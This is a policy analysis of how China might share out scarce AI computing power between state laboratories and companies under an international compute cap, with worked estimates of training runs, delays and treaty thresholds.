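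A voucher for 10 million yuan is real help for a start-up, but it hardly matters to a large company. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The voucher would cover about one three-thousandth of that.

The way China judges its regional leaders helps to explain why cities spend this money on companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from China's main AI conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), lists four measures: innovation, jobs, business and tax growth, and social stability. A laboratory helps mainly with innovation.

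Subsidies, though, lower the price for one buyer without adding machines, so they don't determine who gets chips first when there are too few. A start-up with a voucher could still find that Alibaba had already booked the cluster it wanted, and if every customer had a voucher, the cluster's owner could charge more.

### Whole machines for laboratories

Peng Cheng Laboratory has received a different kind of support, in the form of entire machines. Nobody has published what Cloud Brain III costs, but a reported order by DeepSeek gives a rough price for the chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) puts the order at 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated value of $2.56 billion. That is $16,000 a chip. At the same price, the roughly 20,500 chips in the finished Cloud Brain III would cost:

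20,500 × $16,000 ≈ $330 million

Beijing's subsidies to companies come to about $1 billion, three times as much. The comparison is crude, because Cloud Brain III uses an older type of chip and the figure for it leaves out buildings, storage and network. It also covers only one laboratory and one city, though other laboratories have machines and other cities subsidise companies. Still, it suggests that public money for compute has not gone overwhelmingly to laboratories.

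Unlike a subsidised company, the laboratory controls a large cluster, so it doesn't have to outbid anyone for time on Cloud Brain III. In a shortage, that control may be more valuable than a discount, and under a cap it would be even more valuable.

There is much less evidence about the other three laboratories, since none of them has a publicly documented machine of that size. Support for Peng Cheng may therefore be due more to Guangdong and Shenzhen, and to the planning ministry's interest in that one project, than to how China treats its state laboratories in general.

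### Guidance on which chips to buy

In November 2025 the Chinese government was reported to have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

This guidance applies only where public money is involved, so it affects laboratories more than companies. A new machine for a state-backed laboratory would almost always involve public funds, while a private data centre might have accepted none. The guidance is the best evidence that laboratories had to use Chinese chips before companies did. But it could also affect a company that took a local grant or rented from a city's computing centre.

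The four laboratories did not all switch at the same time. Peng Cheng moved to Ascend chips in 2019, almost three years before the American controls, apparently as Huawei's partner rather than on anyone's orders. Shanghai AI Laboratory probably trained Intern-S1 on Nvidia chips as late as 2025. If an earlier order covered all state laboratories, it was either not public or not strictly enforced.

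Companies faced looser guidance in the dispute over the H200, an Nvidia chip that the United States agreed to let China buy in January 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the chip, but *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by the American research group Emerging Technology Observatory, describes Chinese commentary in which officials regard it as an attempt to make China dependent again.

The government told companies to pause their H200 orders. It also considered a quota requiring H200 buyers to buy a certain share of Chinese chips too (The Decoder, *China expected to approve Nvidia H200 imports this quarter after initial hesitation*, 2026). Either measure would mainly have affected large companies, which had the money to buy H200s in bulk.

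A week later, on 13 January, Reuters relayed a report that the government had told some technology companies it would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. On its face, this was the most direct sign that researchers might get priority over commercial users for a chip both wanted.

I would not give the exception much weight. The same report called the directive "deliberately vague", and Liu reports in *China Approves First Batch of Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports* that China did approve a first batch. Officials also wanted fewer people to depend on the foreign chip covered by the exception, so it may reflect how few chips a university needs. The exception would have done little for Peng Cheng or BAAI, because both are on the Entity List.

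Universities and research institutes still obtain restricted American-designed chips, but in tiny numbers. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 in procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, worth about 12 million yuan. If all 56 were as fast as Nvidia's A100, they would supply about 17 PFLOPS, or 0.1% of Cloud Brain III's planned speed. The buyers that C4ADS names include CAICT, with four A100s, but none of the four laboratories.

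### Who gets Huawei's chips

Guidance to buy Chinese chips is only useful if there are enough of them. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the Ascend 910C, the chip in Cloud Brain III, had sold out in China by August 2026. Some of Huawei's customers therefore had to wait.

The government has openly rationed chips earlier in the supply chain, at the factory. Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), China's largest contract chip maker, produces AI chips for Huawei and its competitors. A November 2025 press article carried by Magzter reported that shortages were so severe that the authorities were intervening in the distribution of SMIC's output and trying to put Huawei's needs first. DeepSeek had delayed a model earlier that year because it lacked chips.

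SMIC appears to have agreed in late 2025 to set aside a limited amount of capacity for Chinese designers other than Huawei, including Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads, and was expected to give them more in 2026, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis in the journal *American Affairs*. Officials disagreed about how far to favour Huawei. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and the planning ministry, the NDRC, backed it, while the industry ministry worried that it had too much influence.

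All of this determines who makes AI chips but not who uses them, and no public directive ranks laboratories against companies among Huawei's customers. The size of customers' orders gives some indication of who will use the chips. DeepSeek's reported order is for nearly eight times as many chips as the finished Cloud Brain III would contain. Its founder told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. One of AsiaOne's sources said Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026.

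Meanwhile Cloud Brain III was late and, in October 2026, apparently still 6,000 PFLOPS short of its planned speed. At 300 PFLOPS each, about 20 of Huawei's 910C supernodes would have filled the gap:

6,000 ÷ 300 = 20

Huawei's customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these supernodes by September. Just 2% of them would have finished the machine, and the government could easily have arranged that if it had wanted the laboratory supplied first. The building, the power supply or the budget might have caused the delay, rather than chips. Still, the delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that Huawei gives priority to laboratories on the national facility list.

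### Nvidia chips abroad

Until November 2026, companies could also ease the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Graylin and colleagues report that in mid-2026 training frontier models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese developers used through partners abroad. Chinese engineers told them that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. In one overseas arrangement, the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

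Peng Cheng and BAAI had fewer options. Being on the Entity List largely cut them off even from the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China, which unlisted companies could buy while American rules allowed it. The listing may not have ruled out renting chips, since a rented chip never reaches the customer, but a data centre that needed more chips from Nvidia had good reason to turn a listed laboratory away.

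However, the company Zhipu, also called Z.AI, is on the Entity List too, and it still stands to lose time on its next large model if it cannot use computing power abroad. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab do not appear to be listed, so in principle they could have rented chips as companies did. There is no public sign that any of the four did so on a large scale.

The United States narrowed this route on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Data centres that already provided this much had 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

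The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit arithmetic the limit is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 750 PFLOPS

The 750 PFLOPS that a Chinese company could still rent without a licence is about three-quarters of the capacity of Cloud Brain II. At 30% of rated speed, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly half of DeepSeek-V3's main training run. That is enough to serve users or train a modest model, but not to train a new frontier model in a reasonable time. The company could not easily get around the limit by using several sites, because the rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network.

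### What companies expect to lose

Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. If compute alone determined the gap, that would imply at least half of Moonshot's development compute is abroad. The real share may be smaller, because switching to unfamiliar Chinese chips would also take engineers' time.

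This forecast is one of the few available estimates of how a sudden loss of compute would affect a leading Chinese developer. It comes from anonymous sources and describes a company that loses its best chips, while a cap might leave Moonshot with good chips but fewer of them. If the forecast is roughly right, though, a rule that gave state-backed laboratories priority and halved Moonshot's compute could also halve how often Moonshot releases a major model.

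Zhipu's case is less clear because the shortage of compute is not the only cause of the delay to GLM-5.5. Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026, and the new American rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But part of the delay came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to stop other developers from training on their models' answers. In November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The delay could also affect Shanghai AI Laboratory, which based its newest model on one of Zhipu's.

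The largest companies are turning to Chinese suppliers. Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to them, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, AsiaOne reports. At about 7 yuan to the dollar and $16,000 a chip, half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy:

15 billion ÷ (16,000 × 7) ≈ 134,000 chips

That one-year figure for a single company is more than six times the number in the finished Cloud Brain III. Chinese factories already could not keep up with demand, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea.

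Overseas compute had made it easier for the Chinese government to share out domestic chips. When Moonshot trained a model in Malaysia, it left more Ascend chips for everyone else. If that route closes, companies and laboratories will compete for the same domestic supply, which is closer to the situation under a cap. Three of AsiaOne's sources expected Chinese cloud companies to slow their investment in AI, so the supply may also grow more slowly.

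### Whether Beijing has already chosen

One argument that Beijing would put companies first is its treatment of Huawei. When advanced chips ran short, the leadership favoured Huawei rather than sharing SMIC's output equally or giving it to a public institute. *Innovation under Pressure* suggests this was because Xi Jinping appears to see Huawei as the organisation most able to deliver technical breakthroughs. Under a cap, the same reasoning might lead him to favour DeepSeek over a laboratory with a weaker record at the frontier.

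But Huawei mostly sells its AI chips to others, including Peng Cheng, so helping it did not take compute away from laboratories. The decision also fits the laboratories' case fairly well, since leaders concentrated scarce resources on a national project at the expense of smaller competitors. It does show that the government will ration when a shortage is bad enough, and not necessarily equally.

Companies have obtained many more chips than laboratories, but this is weaker evidence than it seems of how chips would be shared under a cap, when having the money would not be enough. DeepSeek could place its order because its investors, some of them state-owned, gave it the money. Officials allowed such purchases, but letting a company buy chips in a growing market is much easier than taking chips from a laboratory to give to the company.

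The NDRC is probably the most relevant ministry, because its growing role in AI policy would make it a natural choice to divide a capped allowance. It backs Huawei, a very large company, and has accepted a state laboratory's Cloud Brain III as a national facility, and it has not had to turn either down.

That may change in 2027. If Huawei completes Cloud Brain III on time while Tencent and DeepSeek wait for their orders, the case that Beijing would put laboratories first under a cap will look much stronger. If the companies receive their chips while the laboratory is still short of 20 supernodes, that case will be hard to make.

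## What three ways of dividing an allowance would do

Suppose, for illustration, that an international agreement held China to 795,000 PFLOPS of AI computing power, half of what it had at the end of 2025, and that the four state-backed laboratories had 30,000 PFLOPS between them before the cut. Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain II and the finished Cloud Brain III would account for about 17,000 PFLOPS of that. The other 13,000 is a guess, because the remaining three laboratories have no public figures for their main machines.

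The government could apply a pro rata rule, which cuts every holder's compute by the same proportion. It could spare the laboratories and make everyone else absorb the cut. Or it could use the cap to build the laboratories up, for example by giving them a fifth of the allowance.

| Rule | Laboratories (PFLOPS) | All others (PFLOPS) | Others' loss compared with pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 15,000 | 780,000 | None |
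| Laboratories spared any cut | 30,000 | 765,000 | About 2% |
| Laboratories raised to a fifth | 159,000 | 636,000 | About 18% |

Sparing the laboratories would take very little compute from everyone else. Even if the laboratories held 60,000 PFLOPS, twice the assumed amount, everyone else's share of the allowance would shrink by only about 4%. Raising the laboratories to a fifth of the allowance would leave them with more than five times as much compute as before the cap, and everyone else with 59% less.

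Under the pro rata rule, Peng Cheng would have to switch off part of Cloud Brain III even if the other three laboratories gave up all their chips. Once finished, the machine would have 16,000 PFLOPS, more than the rule would allow all four laboratories combined.

"All others" covers far more than DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, because it also includes telecoms operators, universities and city computing centres. If AI developers held half of the 780,000 PFLOPS and the government took the laboratories' extra 144,000 entirely from them, the developers would lose 37% of their share, rather than the 18% they would lose if the cut were spread evenly across the group. Who loses computing power to the laboratories could therefore matter as much as the size of the laboratories' gain.

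### The size of the training runs

Suppose the finished Cloud Brain III spent 90 days on one training run and achieved 35% of its rated speed:

16 × 10^18 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations

The 35% is slightly optimistic, since earlier estimates for this machine used 30%. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A first large run might therefore do worse.

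A 90-day training run on Cloud Brain III would still be large by Chinese standards, with about 15 times the computation used for Moonshot's Kimi K2. K2's successor, Kimi K3, uses 104.2 billion parameters for each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. There is no public token count for K3. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. If K3's count falls between those two, its training run took about 1.0 to 2.3 × 10^25 operations. Cloud Brain III could do roughly two to four and a half times as much in 90 days.

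American runs are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any known run in its data and eleven times the Cloud Brain III run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest American models of 2026, which would be about thirty times the Cloud Brain III run. The companies have not published these totals.

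If the four laboratories put all their chips into one 90-day run, they could perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations under the pro rata rule, 8.2 × 10^25 if the government exempted them, and 4.3 × 10^26 with a fifth of the allowance. Only the last is close to the Grok 4 figure, so only the most generous rule would let state laboratories attempt a run on the American scale, and they would have to use the chips for nothing else for three months.

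### From lost compute to lost time

Developers can make up for lost compute over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed has historically fallen by about a factor of three each year. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

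At that rate, developers who lost 18% would need about two months to get back to where the pro rata rule would have left them:

12 × ln(780 ÷ 636) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.2 months

This assumes that their training runs shrink in proportion to their total compute.

Threefold is near the bottom of recent estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about threefold, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold and uses threefold as a cautious figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, for the compute needed to match a capability another model has already reached.

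| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if laboratories are spared | Delay if laboratories get a fifth | Delay from halving everyone's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 days | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 6 days | 2.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 4 days | 1.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 10-fold | 3 days | 1.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold | 2 days | 0.6 months | 2.0 months |

With Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, giving the laboratories a fifth of the allowance would cause a delay of about one month instead of two. Data from the Chinese company Moonshot are closer to the lower rates. They show an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times between Kimi K2 and K3, which came out a year apart. At that pace, the delay would be 2.7 months.

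At every rate in the table, the cap does far more damage than the way China divides its allowance. The last column understates the cap's effect because it compares the ceiling with the stock at the end of 2025. By June 2026 the official count was about 2,185,000 PFLOPS, so the same ceiling would have required a 64% cut. The gap between the ceiling and what China would have had without it would widen with each further year of forgone growth.

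All these rates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was training on more data relative to a model's size. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

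Developers who could not make their runs larger under a cap would miss this part of the gain. If the compute needed fell by a factof only 1.5 a year, the 18% loss would set them back six months. The evidence for such a slowdown is thin, because the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and its conclusions about modern models rest on extrapolation. Epoch AI also thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, which may depend less on the size of the run.

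Giving the laboratories a fifth of the allowance therefore seems most likely to cause a delay of one to three months, though half a year is possible. If the government took the whole amount from AI developers, as in the 37% case, the delay would be about five months at the threefold rate and 2.4 months at the tenfold rate. For comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

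### One pooled run or many rival ones

The number of projects sharing the compute may matter more than the total amount, but the delay estimate is based only on the total. With 159,000 PFLOPS, the laboratories could do ten separate runs the size of the Cloud Brain III example or one run ten times as large. By the earlier measure, a tenfold larger run is equivalent to about two years of better methods if methods improve threefold a year, or one year if they improve tenfold. Either is far longer than the delay the 18% causes anyone else.

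This is the best numerical argument for concentration, but it probably overstates the benefit. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that it was inefficient for its size and notes that the best models don't always use the most compute. A very large model also needs more good data than a small one, and a single team might choose the wrong approach.

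China would also have to put the chips in one place. Reaching 159,000 PFLOPS would take about 204,000 Ascend 910C chips at their estimated speed, twice as many as in Sugon's 100,000-chip system and ten times as many as in the finished Cloud Brain III. The laboratories have never run a system that large.

Pooling does not require a state laboratory. The government could give the same 159,000 PFLOPS to DeepSeek for three months, or to a joint team from several companies. DeepSeek's engineers would be more likely than a laboratory's to make the run succeed, but its rivals would object even more than if a laboratory received the computing power.

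### Experiments and engineers

A company that loses compute can still train a model of the same size if it runs fewer experiments. Most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds this at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu as well as at OpenAI. If the final training run took a quarter of a company's research compute, the company could absorb an 18% loss by cutting its experiments by about 25%, without shrinking that run.

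The company's next model would then look unaffected, and the damage would show up later, in methods it never tested. Small experiments can't fully replace the lost ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and prove. Under a cap, one such test at a state laboratory might take the compute that companies would have used for dozens of smaller tests, and it's hard to know in advance which would teach researchers more.

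Researchers tend to go where they can run experiments, so laboratories with a fifth of the national allowance would find it easier to hire from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Less would be lost by moving compute, because some researchers would move too, though more slowly than the chips. Others might leave the country. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A cap that also bound the United States would make American employers less attractive, though it probably wouldn't eliminate the difference in pay.

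### Science, users and published models

The laboratories would probably use much of their extra compute on science, and companies would serve fewer customers. The earlier estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Flash was that 1,000 PFLOPS can serve about a trillion tokens a day, so the 144,000 PFLOPS that companies and others lose under the most generous rule could serve 144 trillion tokens a day. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT. The loss is therefore about 240,000 tokens per user per day, or 30,000 with a model as large as Kimi K3. People who ask a chatbot a few questions a day would hardly notice, but programmers with AI agents would, because an agent can use 30,000 tokens on one small task.

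Companies might cut service to Chinese users more than to foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues found that ordinary text services earn little inside China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. A company short of chips would therefore have good reason to keep serving its paying customers abroad and limit free use at home. That would conflict with the government's aim of putting AI in every factory and hospital, and officials might well forbid it.

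Companies might lose nothing if the laboratories published their models. If a laboratory released the weights of a model better than any company's, companies could train their own models on its outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that this method lets a developer get close to a stronger model's general abilities with several times less compute. Even halving the compute needed would more than make up for an 18% loss. The method would help companies catch up with the laboratory but not overtake it, and the copies might do better on benchmarks than in real use.

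Chinese developers still mostly publish their models' weights. Moonshot promised on its site to release the full weights of Kimi K3 by the end of July (Kimi, 2026). Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to keep models closed. But according to the same reports from Shanghai, officials were considering limits on exports of the most advanced Chinese models. If the government used part of a scarce national allowance for the country's largest training run, it would have a stronger reason to keep the resulting model in China, and it could give the weights to selected Chinese companies without publishing them.

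### Secrecy

Moving frontier work from companies to the state would make a hidden training run easier to order. It would also leave outsiders with fewer clues, because companies reveal their work when they advertise models, publish papers and lose staff to rivals.

Inspectors could still look for the machine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites have large cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of rooftop equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If the owner deliberately hides the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection.

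An H100 performs about 1 PFLOPS at FP16, so the upper end of that range is about 100,000 PFLOPS, or 12.6% of the example ceiling. That is more than three times what the four laboratories hold in the example. A rule that looked generous to companies could therefore hide a much larger state project.

### Thresholds in the treaty proposals

The worked example assumes a ceiling on China's total computing power, but most published proposals limit something else. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that give numbers: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

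| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Clusters banned above | Approval, licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed limit | 10^22 FLOP; clusters of 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No fixed limit | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10,000 PFLOPS | 10^25 FLOP; 100 PFLOPS |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 PFLOPS | 10^25 FLOP; 1,000 PFLOPS |

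These limits differ a thousandfold, mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the lowest limit as a precaution. A training run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Negotiators could also change the limits later as methods improved.

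### A limit on training runs

At 35% of its rated speed, the finished Cloud Brain III would reach 10^24 operations in about two days, 10^25 in three weeks and 10^27 in nearly six years. Whether a limit on training runs would have any effect on China therefore depends on the threshold.

Under a limit of 10^27, Chinese developers could carry on much as before, since no Chinese training run described so far comes near it. The largest American models of 2026 may already exceed it. Under a limit of 10^25, companies could repeat Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3, but Kimi K3 may have been too large. Under a limit of 10^24, no Chinese company could train a new model like K2, however many chips the government gave it. Giving state laboratories priority over companies would then have almost no effect on frontier development, since neither could legally train frontier models.

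Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed compute limit. This would favor teams that use compute efficiently, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, over teams whose main strength is large machines. Scher and colleagues would also block much of this progress by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

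Most scientific work would fall below a limit of 10^25 operations or more. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S1 from an Alibaba model using about 8.4 × 10^23 additional operations, and specialised biology models need far less. The MIRI draft explicitly allows narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The treaty body could also approve particular training runs for medical or safety purposes.

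Yet that draft would restrict the laboratory's usual method. Developers could keep using older models but could not train them further, known as post-training, with more than 10^23 operations. If inspectors classed Intern-S1's main training stage as post-training, it would exceed the limit more than eightfold. Because the model has 28 billion active parameters, the laboratory could train it on only about 600 billion tokens instead of five trillion. A model with three billion active parameters, like the small version of Intern-S2-Preview, could still use about 5.6 trillion. The laboratory would have a strong reason to make small science models and to stop building general agents, which the exceptions would probably not cover.

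Other state laboratories could face problems unrelated to the size of their training runs. The draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips and into distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar plan. Peng Cheng tests new chip systems with Huawei and is trying to connect the country's computing centres, so some of its most useful work might need permission or have to stop. FlagOS, BAAI's software for mixing different chips, might also attract attention if developers used it across sites.

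### A limit on cluster size

A limit on clusters would directly affect Cloud Brain III. *A Narrow Path* sets its ban at 10,000 PFLOPS, exactly the amount reportedly in trial operation in October 2026. The finished machine would exceed that by 6,000 PFLOPS. To comply, Peng Cheng could either leave out the remaining chips or divide the machine in two and cut the fast links between the halves. Under the limit in *Keep the Future Human*, the laboratory could finish the machine but would need a licence to run it.

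The limits could also affect companies' larger sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the AI data centre Huawei owns at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, or roughly 80,000 PFLOPS. If the site's chips form a single cluster, Huawei would have to split it into at least eight under the stricter limit. The site would meet the looser limit for now, but Epoch AI expects it to grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would exceed that limit too.

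This kind of cap would make the one-fifth rule much less useful to the state. The laboratories would have to split their 159,000 PFLOPS among at least 16 clusters, each subject to the same size limit as a company's. The largest legal cluster could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 35% of its rated speed, slightly more than the high estimate for Kimi K3. Companies could therefore keep training models of roughly their current size, but nobody in China could legally pool chips for a much larger run.

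The MIRI draft would allow large clusters but require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, or about 16 PFLOPS, to move to a site with foreign monitoring. That threshold is a small fraction of one Huawei supernode's capacity, so almost every serious AI developer in China, state or private, would come under inspection. Zhejiang Lab's first 12 satellites, at 5 PFLOPS, would fall below the threshold. The planned constellation of 1,000 POPS would far exceed it, and nobody could move the satellites to a monitored building.

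### A limit on total chips

Only a ceiling on total computing power would make laboratories compete directly with companies for every chip, but none of the four proposals specifies a number for a country's total. The closest measure is the cap on chip production in the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. It would slow or stop the growth of China's stock without taking existing machines away, so the government would have to divide only new chips. Even if the supply of new chips were much smaller, officials could find the few that Cloud Brain III still lacks.

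The ceiling's level would also depend on how negotiators treated China and the United States. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If both countries had to halve what they held, China would face the choices in the worked example. If both had the same ceiling, set at China's current stock, China would have nothing to cut, and the dispute over who gets priority would begin only when someone wanted to expand.

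A pro rata rule would also need a reliable count of what everyone held beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is unclear how many of these chips the official total includes. If it included none and their owners declared them all, the ceiling of 795,000 PFLOPS would cover only about 35% of the country's real holdings. The four laboratories' pro rata share would fall from 15,000 to about 10,600 PFLOPS. A company with smuggled chips would gain from declaring them, if the government promised not to punish it, and part of that gain would come out of the laboratories' share.

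The ceiling might rise over time. Finke expects an agreement to raise its limit in steps as the risks of AI become more manageable. Finke was writing about limits on training, but the same approach could work for total compute. If China began with the pro rata rule and the ceiling later rose by 10%, the government could give all 79,500 extra PFLOPS to the laboratories. They would then have 94,500 PFLOPS, or about 11% of the new total, and companies would keep all the chips they had.
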